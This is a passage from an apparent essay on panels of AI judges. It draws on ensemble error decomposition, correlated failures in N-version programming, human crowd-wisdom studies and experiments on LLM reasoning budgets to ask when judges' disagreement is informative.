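Judges that give marks rather than choose between two verdicts raise the same issue in a form that allows an exact calculation. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, studied groups of neural networks whose outputs are averaged. Their result applies to any set of numerical predictions. If $K$ judges give scores $s_i$ with average $\bar s$, and the correct score is $t$, then

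$$(\bar s - t)^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(s_i - t)^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(s_i - \bar s)^2.$$

The panel's squared error equals the judges' average squared error minus the spread of their scores around their own average. Krogh and Vedelsby call this spread the *ambiguity*, and the equation is known as the ambiguity decomposition.

Suppose an answer deserves 6 out of 10 and three judges give it 4, 8 and 9. Their squared errors are 4, 4 and 9, which average 5.67. Their mean score is 7, and the ambiguity, the average squared distance from that mean, is (9 + 1 + 4)/3 = 4.67. The panel's squared error is therefore 5.67 − 4.67 = 1, lower than any single judge's. If the judges had given 8, 9 and 10 instead, they would have agreed more closely, but their mean would have been three marks too high. The average squared error would have been 9.67 and the ambiguity only 0.67, so the panel's squared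 error would have been 9.

An operator can measure ambiguity without knowing the correct scores, so it is attractive as a warning. Because the panel's squared error can't be negative, the judges' average squared error must be at least as large as the ambiguity. Wide disagreement therefore guarantees that some judges' scores are far from correct, but as Krogh and Vedelsby point out, close agreement does not guarantee that the judges are accurate.

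Ambiguity, the disagreement among networks, can also be used to choose which examples to label. In one experiment, five networks learned to approximate a simple function. Each new training example was the one, out of 800 random inputs, on which the networks disagreed most. The networks had clearly lower errors than when they learned from randomly chosen examples. Disagreement was useful here because it tended to be largest where the networks had not yet learned the function.

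More disagreement doesn't always make the panel more accurate, because a change that raises the ambiguity can also raise the judges' average squared error. On average, adding independent noise with a variance of 3 to each of the three marks above raises the ambiguity by 2 and the judges' average squared error by 3, so the panel's squared error doubles from 1 to 2. More disagreement helps only if the ambiguity rises by more than the judges' average squared error. The equation also compares the panel only with its average judge, so the panel can still be less accurate than its best member.

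### Programs written to the same specification

In N-version programming, a software engineering method that predates AI judges by decades, separate teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run on the same inputs, and the system adopts the majority's output. The programs correspond to judges and the inputs to items. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two systems that instead used disagreement as an alarm. On the Airbus A310, a large enough difference between two programs disconnected the slat and flap control system after a short delay. In the Gothenburg area, railway signals turned red if two programs gave different results. This kind of alarm isn't triggered when both programs make the same mistake.

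Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately also fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 test cases, and then all 27 ran on the same million. Six never failed, and the others each passed more than 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such tests, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

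Knight and Leveson's published failure counts include both nested and crossing errors, sometimes for the same program. Program 20 failed 936 tests, including all 323 that program 8 failed, so whenever exactly one of the two was right, it was program 8. But program 20 shared only three of program 6's 1,149 failures, so each of those two was right on nearly every test the other failed. In both pairs, the programs came from different universities.

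Nested errors can come from a single misconception. At least two students overlooked that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. The oversight caused one program to fail on 231 tests and another to fail on only 37 of those, because it interacted differently with the rest of each program.

### Why separate work is not enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why failures would coincide even if the programmers never communicated. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of all the programs people might write that would fail on input $x$. If two programmers work independently, both programs fail on that particular input with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, this becomes

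$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

If the programs failed independently, only the first term would remain. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so in practice the programs fail together more often than independence predicts. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails together with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25.

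*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) gives a more practical example with two emergency cooling pumps. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably harsh, so the other is more likely to fail too, even though neither pump has affected the other.

The same reasoning applies to judges. Suppose 5% of the available judges fail on each of 80 easy items, and 60% fail on each of 20 hard ones. The average error rate is 16%. Two randomly chosen judges are both wrong 7.4% of the time, compared with 2.6% if their errors were independent, and their errors have a correlation (phi) of 0.36. That is close to the correlation Kohli measured on real panels, although these judges share nothing but the items. A majority of three judges is wrong 13.5% of the time, but the error rate rises to 14.7% with nine judges and 20% with an unlimited panel, which fails on every hard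 item. Eckhardt and Lee construct similar cases in which adding program versions first helps and then makes the system worse than a single program.

In this model, an item's difficulty is the share of judges that fail on it, so it depends on the pool the judges come from. A possible remedy is to draw judges from pools for which different items are difficult.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, worked out what happens when programmers must use different methods, such as different languages or testing procedures. Each method now has its own difficulty function. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give the result for one program from each of two methods:

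$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_1]\,E[\theta_2] + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_1, \theta_2).$$

When the judges come from different pools, a covariance replaces the variance, and it can be negative. In the example above, suppose the second judge comes from a pool with the same error rates but a different set of 20 hard items. The two judges are then wrong together 1.35% of the time, about half the rate for independent errors. If both pools find the same items hard, the rate returns to 7.4%.

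It is unclear whether real methods differ this much. Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one in another experiment, but they describe the negative case as rather contrived. They also warn that pairing a good method with a different but much less reliable one can be worse than using the good method twice.

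Diversity can make majority votes less accurate even when all the methods are equally reliable. If three judges each make 20 errors on 100 items and are all wrong on the same 20, the majority is right on 80. If their errors are instead spread over 30 items, with exactly two judges wrong on each, the errors overlap less and the effective number of judges rises from 1 to 1.7, but the majority is right on only 70. The disagreement is still perfectly informative, because the lone dissenter is always right. An operator who had discovered this pattern on labelled items could follow the dissenter and get all 100 right.

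### The experiment repeated with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Forty-eight of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the initial 200 tests. In the million tests that followed, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with an expected 115. Many of the failing programs had the same geometry error. They calculated the circle that passes through three points, but the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

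Switching to a different agent did not reliably remove the overlap. Of 158 pairs of failing programs from different agents, 87 failed on exactly the same tests, 50 showed no positive correlation, and 21 overlapped in part.

Voting still helped: on average, a single program failed on 387 tests and a majority of three failed on 131. But 27 of the 48 programs never failed, and no vote could improve on those, so voting helped someone who had to pick programs at random. The shared mistake also limited the benefit, since the worst groups of three still failed on 419 tests.

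In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) divided the improvement that voting makes over the average member by the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. With programs from twelve models on 224 problems, groups of five programs achieved 0.44 of the possible gain, but only 0.24 when all five came from one model. Changing the prompt barely affected how much failures overlapped, and they overlapped more on edge cases such as maximum-size inputs.

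For judges A, B and C, this measure is 0 when their errors are nested and 1 when they are independent. This ranks the two panels sensibly, but the independent panel scores 1 even though its majority beats A by only 0.2 items, because the measure compares the panel with its average member. An operator who already has a good judge could not tell from a high score whether to add two weaker ones.

### Budget, context and capacity

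Applying the model from software engineering to each way of varying a panel means asking whether the handicap makes the judge worse at items that were already hard or changes which items are hard. Handicaps of the first kind produce nested errors.

If extra reasoning only ever corrects mistakes, the errors of a small-budget judge and a large-budget judge are nested, meaning that the small-budget judge also gets wrong every item the large-budget judge gets wrong. Crossing errors occur only if longer reasoning sometimes turns a correct first verdict into a wrong one. In the kettle case, a judge with a large budget might find the exception for faulty goods and then wrongly apply a later clause about opened packaging, while a quick judge that recognised the usual rule for faulty goods would be right.

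When judges see different context, how informative their disagreement is depends largely on whether one judge's material contains the other's. If one judge has the whole returns policy and another has only an extract, the second usually just has more ways to fail. It can do better only if the rest of the policy is misleading, or so long that the first judge misses the relevant line. Two judges that see different parts have a better chance of each being right on cases the other gets wrong, since each may have evidence the other lacks. But both may be wrong if a case requires both parts.

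A smaller model may fail wherever a larger one does, particularly if the two had similar training. A model with different training may fail on different items, but it may also be so much weaker that its disagreements are mostly mistakes.

In each case, an operator can run both judges on labelled items and count how often the weaker one is right and the stronger one wrong. Some of these cases will occur by chance, because two runs of the same judge also differ sometimes. The operator therefore needs to compare the count with the number of its own errors that the stronger judge corrects on a second run.

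## How people differ in judgment, and what that does for a group

Psychologists have long measured how people differ in memory, speed and habits of thought, and experiments on averaging people's estimates give some idea of which differences help a group.

### Telling ability from luck

A single test score mixes lasting ability with chance, such as a lapse of attention or a lucky guess. Psychologists therefore give many people many tasks and look for differences that recur. In the simplest model, each score is a stable part plus momentary noise. The test's *reliability* is the share of the variation between people that comes from the stable part. Researchers can estimate it by giving the test twice, because only the stable part should make the two sets of scores agree. Noise also lowers the correlation between different tests. If two abilities correlate at 0.8 but each test has a reliability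 of 0.6, the scores will correlate at only 0.8 × √(0.6 × 0.6) = 0.48.

People who do well on one mental test tend to do somewhat better on others. Factor analysis summarises this by treating each score as a weighted sum of a few unmeasured traits, plus a remainder specific to the test. If two tests share only one trait, with a weight of 0.7 in one and 0.6 in the other, they should correlate at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If they correlate more strongly, perhaps because both use words, the researcher adds a second trait. The traits describe how scores vary together, and the brain may not have a separate mechanism for each.

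Three of these traits resemble the limits proposed for AI judges. *Working memory capacity* is how much a person can keep in mind while using it. Crawford, Landy and Salthouse (2016), in *Spatial Working Memory Capacity Predicts Bias in Estimates of Location*, used scores from a running span test, in which a dot appears in one square of a grid after another. The sequence stops at an unpredictable point, and the person clicks on the last four squares in order. Among the 778 adults tested, scores on this test and on a second version with letters correlated at 0.53, so memory for letters only roughly predicts memory for places.

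*Processing speed* is how quickly someone completes easy mental steps. A typical test counts how many digits a person can replace with matching symbols in a couple of minutes. *Reflection* is the disposition to question a first answer, and tests of it use questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, on which day did it cover half the lake? Many people answer 24, but the right answer is 47. Scores on these questions also depend on arithmetic skill and on whether the person has seen the question before.

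### How a limit can change the method

A person with less time or memory might simply make more mistakes of the same kind as everyone else. *Resource-rational analysis* gives a reason to expect different mistakes. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, start from the fact that thinking uses time and effort that a person could spend on something else. The best method, $h^*$, is the one that does best after subtracting this cost:

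$$h^* = \arg\max_{h}\,\bigl(E[\text{value of the result}] - E[\text{cost of the thinking}]\bigr),$$

where $h$ ranges over the methods that a human brain can carry out. A researcher who uses this approach defines the problem, lists the available mental operations and their costs, works out the best method and compares its predictions with what people do. If the predictions fail, the researcher revises the assumptions and starts again.

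That freedom to revise is also a weakness, because researchers can make many habits look sensible by choosing suitable limits. Lieder and Griffiths offer the approach as a tool for building models and say it is too early to know how closely people fit the ideal. They also cite evidence that people gather more information than is worthwhile before some simple visual decisions.

One example is the number of memories a person consults. Suppose someone chooses between two options by recalling past cases, each of which has a 70% chance of pointing to the better option. Following the majority of three cases instead of a single case raises their accuracy from 70% to 78%. To make the most right choices per hour, they should recall three cases only if recalling each one takes less than about a sixteenth as long as the rest of the decision. This trade-off may explain why people often seem to decide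 from one or a few samples, as Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) note in *One and Done?*. Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) found more direct evidence of small samples. In four experiments, they predicted people's estimates better by assuming that people recall a few cases when asked, within the limits of short-term memory, than by assuming that they had already summarised many.

Small samples can mislead a group even when its members' errors are independent. Suppose one in 20 of a supplier's deliveries arrives spoiled, and buyers estimate the share from memory. A buyer who recalls 50 deliveries will typically be off by about three percentage points. A buyer who recalls only five will remember no spoiled ones 77% of the time ($0.95^5$) and answer "none", and will otherwise answer 20% or more. The average answer of many buyers who each recall five deliveries would still be close to 5%, because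 their errors cancel. But if nine of these buyers voted on whether the supplier ever delivers spoiled goods, the majority would say no about 97% of the time.

A buyer with room for only five memories might sensibly switch to a method that always includes the worst delivery. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* suggests that people's tendency to give extreme events too much weight may be a rational use of limited time. With this method, every buyer would notice the problem, but their average estimate would be about 24%, and asking more buyers would not bring it down. The memory limit would then produce a shared overestimate instead of the scattered errors of the earlier method.

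Test scores alone often can't show which method people used. In earlier research, people with low short-term memory capacity did better at a task that involved detecting correlations. One explanation is that they rely on smaller samples, which tend to exaggerate correlations. Gaissmaier, Schooler and Rieskamp (2006), in *Simple predictions fueled by capacity limitations*, considered another explanation, that these people perceive the same correlation as everyone else but make simpler predictions from it.

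### Asking the same person twice

If an answer depends on a small sample of what someone knows, a second answer may draw on a different sample, and the average of the two should be more accurate. Vul and Pashler tested this in 2008 with eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. After answering all eight, participants unexpectedly had to give a second, different guess for each. *Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) lists mean squared errors of 555 for the first guesses, 638 for the second and 508 for the averages.

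Hourihan and Benjamin (2010) asked whether this benefit depends on memory span. They reasoned that people with low spans can assemble less of what they remember into one guess, so their two guesses should have less in common. They collected two guesses in one session from each of 170 people, and averaging helped those with lower spans more. Across the whole sample, the benefit was small. The mean squared error was 502 for first guesses, 565 for second guesses and 484 for their averages. The sample's mean improvement from averaging was 0.16 standard deviations over the first guess and 0.61 over the second, using the standard deviation of the improvement across people.

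A simple model shows how a low span could increase the benefit of averaging a person's own guesses. Suppose two people each know ten equally unreliable facts about a question, and base each guess on the average of a random selection. The first person can use three facts at a time, and the second can use seven. The errors of the first person's two guesses then correlate at 0.3, and those of the second person's at 0.7. Averaging two guesses reduces the first person's expected squared error by 35%, but the second person's by only 15%. The second person is still more accurate, both before and after averaging. If a guess based on one fact has an expected squared error of 100, averaging reduces the first person's error from 33 to 22 and the second person's from 14 to 12.

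Steegen and colleagues confirmed the general effect in a preregistered replication with 471 students, but did not test the role of memory span. They had another 140 students wait three weeks between guesses, which should make the guesses more independent. Waiting increased the average's advantage over the second guess but not over the first, the opposite of what Vul and Pashler had found. A fairer comparison is between the squared error of the average and the mean squared error of the two guesses. By the ambiguity decomposition, the difference equals the spread between the guesses. On that measure, the benefit of averaging was larger with a delay in both studies, rising from 89 to 129 in the original and from 61 to 86 in the replication.

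Judging whether two photographs show the same face is closer to an AI judge's task, because it requires a verdict rather than a number. In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, combining one person's repeated decisions improved accuracy, but combining different people's decisions improved it more. Waiting several days between decisions made no significant difference.

### Second thoughts and second people

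A much larger dataset shows why other people help more. In three competitions run by a Dutch casino chain, visitors guessed how many objects were in a transparent container shaped like a champagne glass, and many guessed more than once. van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analysed nearly 1.2 million guesses. On a logarithmic scale, they split the error of person $i$'s guess number $j$ into three parts:

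$$x_{ij} = \mu + u_i + v_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the bias everyone shares, $u_i$ is person $i$'s own lasting bias and $v_{ij}$ is noise that changes from guess to guess. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of the personal biases and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise. Averaging infinitely many guesses from one person removes only the noise and leaves an expected squared error of $\mu^2 + \tau^2$. Averaging one guess from each of $T$ people leaves $\mu^2 + (\tau^2+\sigma^2)/T$. The two errors are equal when $T = 1 + \sigma^2/\tau^2$.

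Personal bias varied about twice as much as noise, so $T$ was about 1.5, which means that any number of guesses from one person was worth less than one guess from each of two people. Longer gaps between guesses helped. The correlation between a person's first two guesses was above 0.8 when they made both at once and about 0.5 when they waited several weeks. But people chose when to guess again, so the delay may not be the only cause.

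The table shows what averaging does if one estimate has an expected squared error of 9 and all of that error comes from a single source.

| Source of error | One estimate | Nine estimates from one person | One estimate from each of nine people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary noise | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Personal bias | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Shared bias | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Shared bias can remain even in a very large crowd. In the 2015 competition, the geometric mean of more than 400,000 guesses was 86% too high, and about half of the individual guesses were closer to the truth than the mean was.

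Expertise can remove the benefit of asking one person again without removing the benefit of asking others. In two experiments, people saw between 50 and 100 asterisks for two seconds and estimated how many there were. Without training, averaging one person's estimates improved accuracy, and averaging different people's estimates improved it more. A second set of participants first did 12 practice trials with feedback, and the squared error of their first estimates was about a fifth of the untrained group's. Averaging each trained person's own estimates didn't help, because they gave nearly the same answer every time. Their answers were still biased, though, and averaging across people still helped. Twelve practice trials are a modest form of expertise, and other skills may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to treat a judge's consistency as evidence that it is right. It resembles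 what Yang and colleagues found when they sampled the same AI judge repeatedly.

### When low memory capacity adds bias

Hourihan and Benjamin's result concerns noise, which averaging can reduce. Crawford and colleagues found that people with low working memory capacity also tend to show more bias. In one task, participants saw a dot on a screen for a second and then clicked where it had been. In a harder version, they saw three dots one after another and had to click where one of them had been.

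Earlier theories held that people combine an uncertain memory of the dot with a general idea of where dots tend to be, such as the middle of the left or right half of the screen. If $m$ is the precision of the memory and $c$ the precision of the general idea, the best weight to put on the general idea is

$$b = \frac{c}{c+m}.$$

A less precise memory therefore calls for more weight on the general idea. In the three-dot task the average weight was about 0.15, so if a dot was 10 cm from the middle of its half, a person using that weight would place it about 1.5 cm too close to the middle. Using the general idea can make an individual more accurate, because it makes estimates from an unreliable memory vary less. But it shifts the estimates of everyone who does this in the same direction, and averaging can't remove that shift.

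People with lower spatial working memory capacity had less precise memories and put more weight on the general idea, as the theory predicts. A capacity one standard deviation lower went with a weight 0.24 standard deviations higher in the one-dot task and 0.32 higher in the three-dot task. These associations are modest, and the study didn't experimentally change anyone's memory capacity.

The theory also failed to describe many participants. In the one-dot task, it fitted best for 40% of them. A constant shift, usually towards the edge of the screen, fitted best for another 39%, and a mixture of the two for the remaining 20%. Whether these differences help a group depends on the item. When a dot is near the edge of the screen, the bias the theory describes pulls answers inwards while the constant shift usually pushes them outwards, so the errors partly cancel. When a dot is close to the midline,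 both push answers outwards, and the group shares the error.

Crawford and colleagues caution that participants did not fall into three clear types. The habits also carried over only weakly from one task to the other, with correlations of 0.19 to 0.36, compared with 0.50 to 0.55 for memory precision. This may be partly because a person's habits are hard to estimate from few trials, but people may also change their approach to suit the task.

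The choice of strategy also determines how much a memory limit hurts. In *Strategy-dependent effects of working-memory limitations on human perceptual decision-making*, Schapiro and colleagues asked people to report the average position of several disks after a delay. Some participants seemed to work out the average immediately and remember only that, while others seemed to remember every disk and average them at the end. In the researchers' model, a single remembered position drifts at a rate $\sigma_1^2$, and each of $N$ positions remembered at once drifts at a rate $\sigma_1^2 N^A$, where $A$ measures how strongly the extra load increases that person's drift. Averaging at the end divides this rate by $N$, giving $\sigma_1^2 N^{A-1}$. With five disks, error builds up less than half as fast for someone who remembers all of them as for someone who stores only the average if $A = 0.5$, but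 more than twice as fast if $A = 1.5$.

### Mixing quick and careful judgments

Researchers can also change people's methods deliberately. In *On an effective and efficient method*, participants guessed twice, the second time from another person's perspective. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than the first guess for 93 of 150 participants in one experiment and 24 of 28 in another.

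*Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* (Keck and Tang, 2020) describes the closest human parallel to a panel with varied reasoning budgets. Keck and Tang told some people to answer by intuition, within seven or ten seconds, and others to think carefully for as long as they liked. They then averaged the answers within each group, which was all quick, all careful, or an even mix. The table shows the average error of the largest groups.

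| Task | Careful | Quick | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of historical events (years) | 87.7 | 82.0 | 52.3 |
| Chances of football results (percentage points from betting odds) | 15.9 | 14.3 | 10.5 |
| Body weight from a photograph (pounds) | 27.2 | 33.5 | 19.8 |

The mixed groups did best on all three tasks. On the football task, errors correlated at 0.79 between two careful people and 0.83 between two quick people, but at only 0.41 between a careful and a quick person. On the weight task, which Keck and Tang had preregistered, quick individuals were clearly less accurate than careful ones, with an average error of 39 pounds against 32, but including them still helped.

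This benefit is surprisingly large. If the careful group overestimates someone's weight by 27 pounds and the quick group by 33, a half-and-half group will overestimate it by about 30. An average error of 19.8 pounds is possible only if the quick and careful groups erred in opposite directions on many of the photographs. Keck and Tang did not measure which cues people used, so it is unclear why this would happen, and the result needs independent replication. The quick participants had both a time limit and an instruction to trust their intuition, so we can't tell whether a time limit alone would have the same effect. Keck and Tang expect quick answers to be of little use in tasks such as formal logic, where intuition is much less accurate.

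A panel of AI judges would need to reproduce more than the range of human accuracy, since reversing verdicts at random could produce the same range. People also differ in their lasting biases and in the methods they use, and those differences make a second person more useful than a second guess from the same person. To get the same benefit, the panel would need judges whose biases point in different directions on the same item. A smaller reasoning budget or a shorter extract would therefore have to change how a judge reaches its verdict, without pushing all the restricted judges towards the same mistake.

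## Varying the reasoning budget

The reasoning budget is the easiest of a judge's limits to vary. The operator changes one setting in the request and keeps the model, instructions and material the same. But the available settings work in different ways, and some hardly change how the judge reasons.

### What each setting does to a run

The crudest way to vary the budget is a token limit. The model writes its reasoning before its verdict, and the provider cuts the text off at the limit. Unless the prompt mentions the limit, the model cannot adjust its reasoning to fit, so a low limit usually leaves the operator with no verdict rather than a hasty one. In the kettle case, a judge limited to 200 tokens would begin the same clause-by-clause reading as a judge limited to 4,000, and its text would break off somewhere in the second clause.

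If verdicts that are missing because a judge ran out of tokens count as wrong, the experiment largely measures how wordy each model is. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, gave models up to 4,096 tokens for graduate-level science questions. Qwen-3 32B still ran out of tokens on 59.7% of the questions, while LLaMA-3.3 70B ran out on 0.5%.

A model can still give an answer when its reasoning is cut short. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) took a model's reasoning up to a chosen line, added a sentence announcing that the answer was now clear, and let the model fill in the answer. This is closer to telling a person that time is up. But the model has to answer from reasoning that was cut off, and it might have reasoned differently if it had been told at the start that it had only a few lines.

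With an effort setting such as low, medium or high, the operator sends only a label, and the provider and the model's training determine how long the model reasons. The same label can therefore have very different effects. When Rao and Callison-Burch requested high effort instead of the default in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the typical amount of text per submission rose by 126% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 39% for GPT-5.6 Luna and only 12% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose default was apparently close to high already. Claude Opus 4.7 sets its own reasoning length and accepts no manual budget (Grayzel, 2026, *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*). An operator who varies effort therefore needs to count the tokens each judge actually wrote, since a panel with different effort settings may still consist of nearly identical judges.

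Some models also have a switch that turns off the separate block of reasoning before the visible answer, but the model may then reason in the answer instead. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with its thinking mode disabled, still worked through explicit steps in 99.9% of its answers to open-ended questions. Across the models tested, such steps were least common on yes/no questions and more common on multiple-choice ones. Strict instructions to give only the answer raised five models' share of bare answers to open-ended questions from almost zero to about 40%, and lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points.

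Turning off reasoning should work better for a judge that only picks one of two replies than for a model answering open-ended questions. But many judging prompts ask for an explanation before the verdict, and writing one restores much of the reasoning budget the operator meant to remove.

### Effort as a ceiling

In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) tested how much difference the effort setting makes in practice. They ran GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high effort on six sets of problems, including sums written in digits and in words, syllogisms and judgments about causes. They counted the reasoning tokens and compared the counts with how long people had taken on the same problems.

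The models wrote almost the same amount on arithmetic at high effort as at low effort. The effort setting had a larger effect on tasks that led to longer reasoning, but the effect was still small compared with the differences between tasks. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting acts as a maximum length, and that training mostly determines how many tokens a model uses on a particular problem.

The models wrote more on the problems that took people longer, and did so about equally at all three effort settings. Across the six tasks, the average number of tokens correlated with average human response time at 0.893 at low effort, 0.887 at medium and 0.892 at high. Within single tasks, the correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.91, with little change between settings. This is weak evidence that the correlation would hold under a budget that restricted the models substantially, because the budget here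 barely restricted them. Hu and Wang make the same point, and their Bayesian tests favour "no effect" but do not establish it.

A ceiling only matters on items where the model would otherwise have written more. If models write more on problems that take people longer, the ceiling will tend to affect hard items. A judge with a ceiling would then perform like the same judge without one on easy items and worse on hard ones, which would produce nested errors.

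### The same questions at seven limits

Guedes de Souza and Panisson's experiment shows what happens to individual items as the limit rises. They asked four models 2,017 questions with limits of 64, 128, 256 and so on up to 4,096 tokens. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science). Each model therefore has seven marks for each question, and the marks follow one of four patterns:

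- right at every limit;
- wrong at small limits, then right at all larger ones;
- right at some limit but wrong at a larger one;
- wrong at every limit.

The second pattern was the most common for every model on every set of questions. Losing an answer at a larger limit was rarest for GPT-OSS 20B on GSM8K, where it happened on 3.6% of the questions, and most common for LLaMA-3 8B on GPQA-Diamond, where it happened on 25.8%.

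If two judges differ only in their token limit, questions with the second pattern produce nested errors, and questions with a lost answer can produce crossing ones. GPT-OSS 20B got about 48% of the GSM8K questions right with 256 tokens and about 95% with 4,096. It lost an answer on at most 3.6% of the questions, so it must have gained one on roughly 46% to 50%. When only one of the two runs is right, it is the one with the smaller limit at most 7% of the time, so that run's disagreement would almost never be a reason to change the other's answer.

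Extra reasoning may spoil fewer right answers than these rates suggest. Some answers are lost only because a run hit the limit, so Guedes de Souza and Panisson recounted using only runs that finished. The highest rate fell from 25.8% to 19.1%. For Qwen-3 32B on GSM8K, the rate fell from 11.7% to 3.3%, while for LLaMA-3.3 70B on MATH-500 it barely changed, from 10.6% to 10.3%. They attribute the remaining losses to "overthinking", in which a model reaches a right answer but abandons it after more reasoning.

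I̶t is hard to see how that could be the explanation.

The models ran at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next token, and the prompts never mentioned the limit. A run that finished within 512 tokens should therefore produce the same text when the limit is 4,096. If the answer differs, something other than the limit must have changed.

In practice, identical requests often get different replies, and two of the four models ran on the servers of several companies. LLaMA-3 8B, which ran on three, accounts for 712 of the 1,193 pairs of finished runs in which the model answered correctly under the smaller limit and incorrectly under the larger one. Using several providers can't explain all of these switches from right to wrong, since LLaMA-3.3 70B had only one provider and accounts for 297. But many of them would probably also have occurred in a second run at the same limit.

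The same doubt applies to the overlap between models. When at least one model lost an answer to a question between finished runs, two or more models did so in only 6.4% to 13.8% of cases, depending on the question set. Guedes de Souza and Panisson infer that overthinking is specific to each model, but independent random slips would also rarely fall on the same question.

Caldarella and colleagues provide better evidence of real losses because they followed a single piece of reasoning from start to finish. They cut it at every line break, forced an answer each time, and compared these answers with the final one. Across five models that reason about images, 11% of multiple-choice questions and 24% of free-form ones had a wrong final answer even though an earlier cut had produced the right one. Some of these cases must be lucky guesses, since the model gets many tries. But guessing should succeed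 more often on multiple-choice questions, where the rate was lower.

So a judge that stops early can be right where the same judge would go wrong if it continued, but it is hard to know when to stop. Caldarella and colleagues used the gold label to find the best stopping point. Ordinary early-stopping methods removed up to half of the redundant reasoning but did not prevent the errors that came from continuing. Stopping before any reasoning lowered the accuracy of one of their models, DualMind-VLM, only from 83.3% to 82.9% on questions about diagrams, but from 49.7% to 40.1% on visual mathematics problems.

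All four models were wrong at all seven limits on 1.1% of the GSM8K questions, 10.1% of the GPQA-Diamond questions and 13.6% of the MATH-500 questions. A panel of all 28 combinations of model and limit would not contain a single right vote on these questions. A higher limit than 4,096 might help on some of them, because Qwen-3 32B was often still generating text at that point.

### Why tiny budgets look diverse

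Very small token limits can make models appear to complement each other. Guedes de Souza and Panisson measured the overlap between two models' right answers by dividing the number of questions both got right by the number at least one got right. The overlap averaged 0.048 across pairs of models at 64 tokens, 0.285 at 256 and 0.741 at 4,096.

At the smallest limit, 64 tokens, no model got more than 1.6% of the GSM8K questions right, because almost no answer was finished. The few right answers depended on which model happened to be brief on which question. The models' strengths therefore appear to differ most at this limit, but the differences are uninformative, like those produced by the random reversals of verdicts described earlier.

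The token limit also affects which model performs best. With 256 tokens, LLaMA-3.3 70B beat GPT-OSS 20B on GSM8K by 62.4% to 48.6%. With 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B led all four models with 94.9%, while LLaMA-3.3 70B scored 77.6%. An operator who picks the best judge at one limit could easily have the wrong judge if the limit changes.

### Noise and consistent error

A smaller budget could add random mistakes or consistent ones. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two by putting each question to a model at least 30 times. They split the error into

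$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance},$$

where bias is the error of the model's average answer and variance is the spread of its answers around that average. The split resembles the one between lasting bias and momentary noise in the casino guesses.

On GPQA, larger reasoning budgets made the models more accurate and, except in Claude Sonnet 4, slightly reduced variance as a share of total error. For example, if a larger budget cut total error from 100 to 80 and the variance share from 40% to 38%, variance would fall from 40 to about 30 and squared bias from 60 to about 50. Conversely, a judge with a smaller budget has more variance and more squared bias.

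The extra variance doesn't help a panel. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers and the bias didn't change. The extra bias might be useful if it led to different wrong answers, or affected different questions, from the bias that remains at a large budget, but the variance share can't show whether it does.

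The length of reasoning a model chose mattered more than the budget it was given. For each question, Hägele and colleagues separated the runs with more reasoning than the median from those with less. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but variance made up a much larger share of their error. The same pattern held for questions that drew longer reasoning on average. Reasoning length may therefore be a sign of doubt that an operator can record without extra computation, and a second judge's dissent would be useful only if it added information that length doesn't provide.

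### Judges with reasoning on and off

In all of these experiments, models answered questions. A judge's task is easier in one respect, because it is given an answer to evaluate, so reasoning may help it less.

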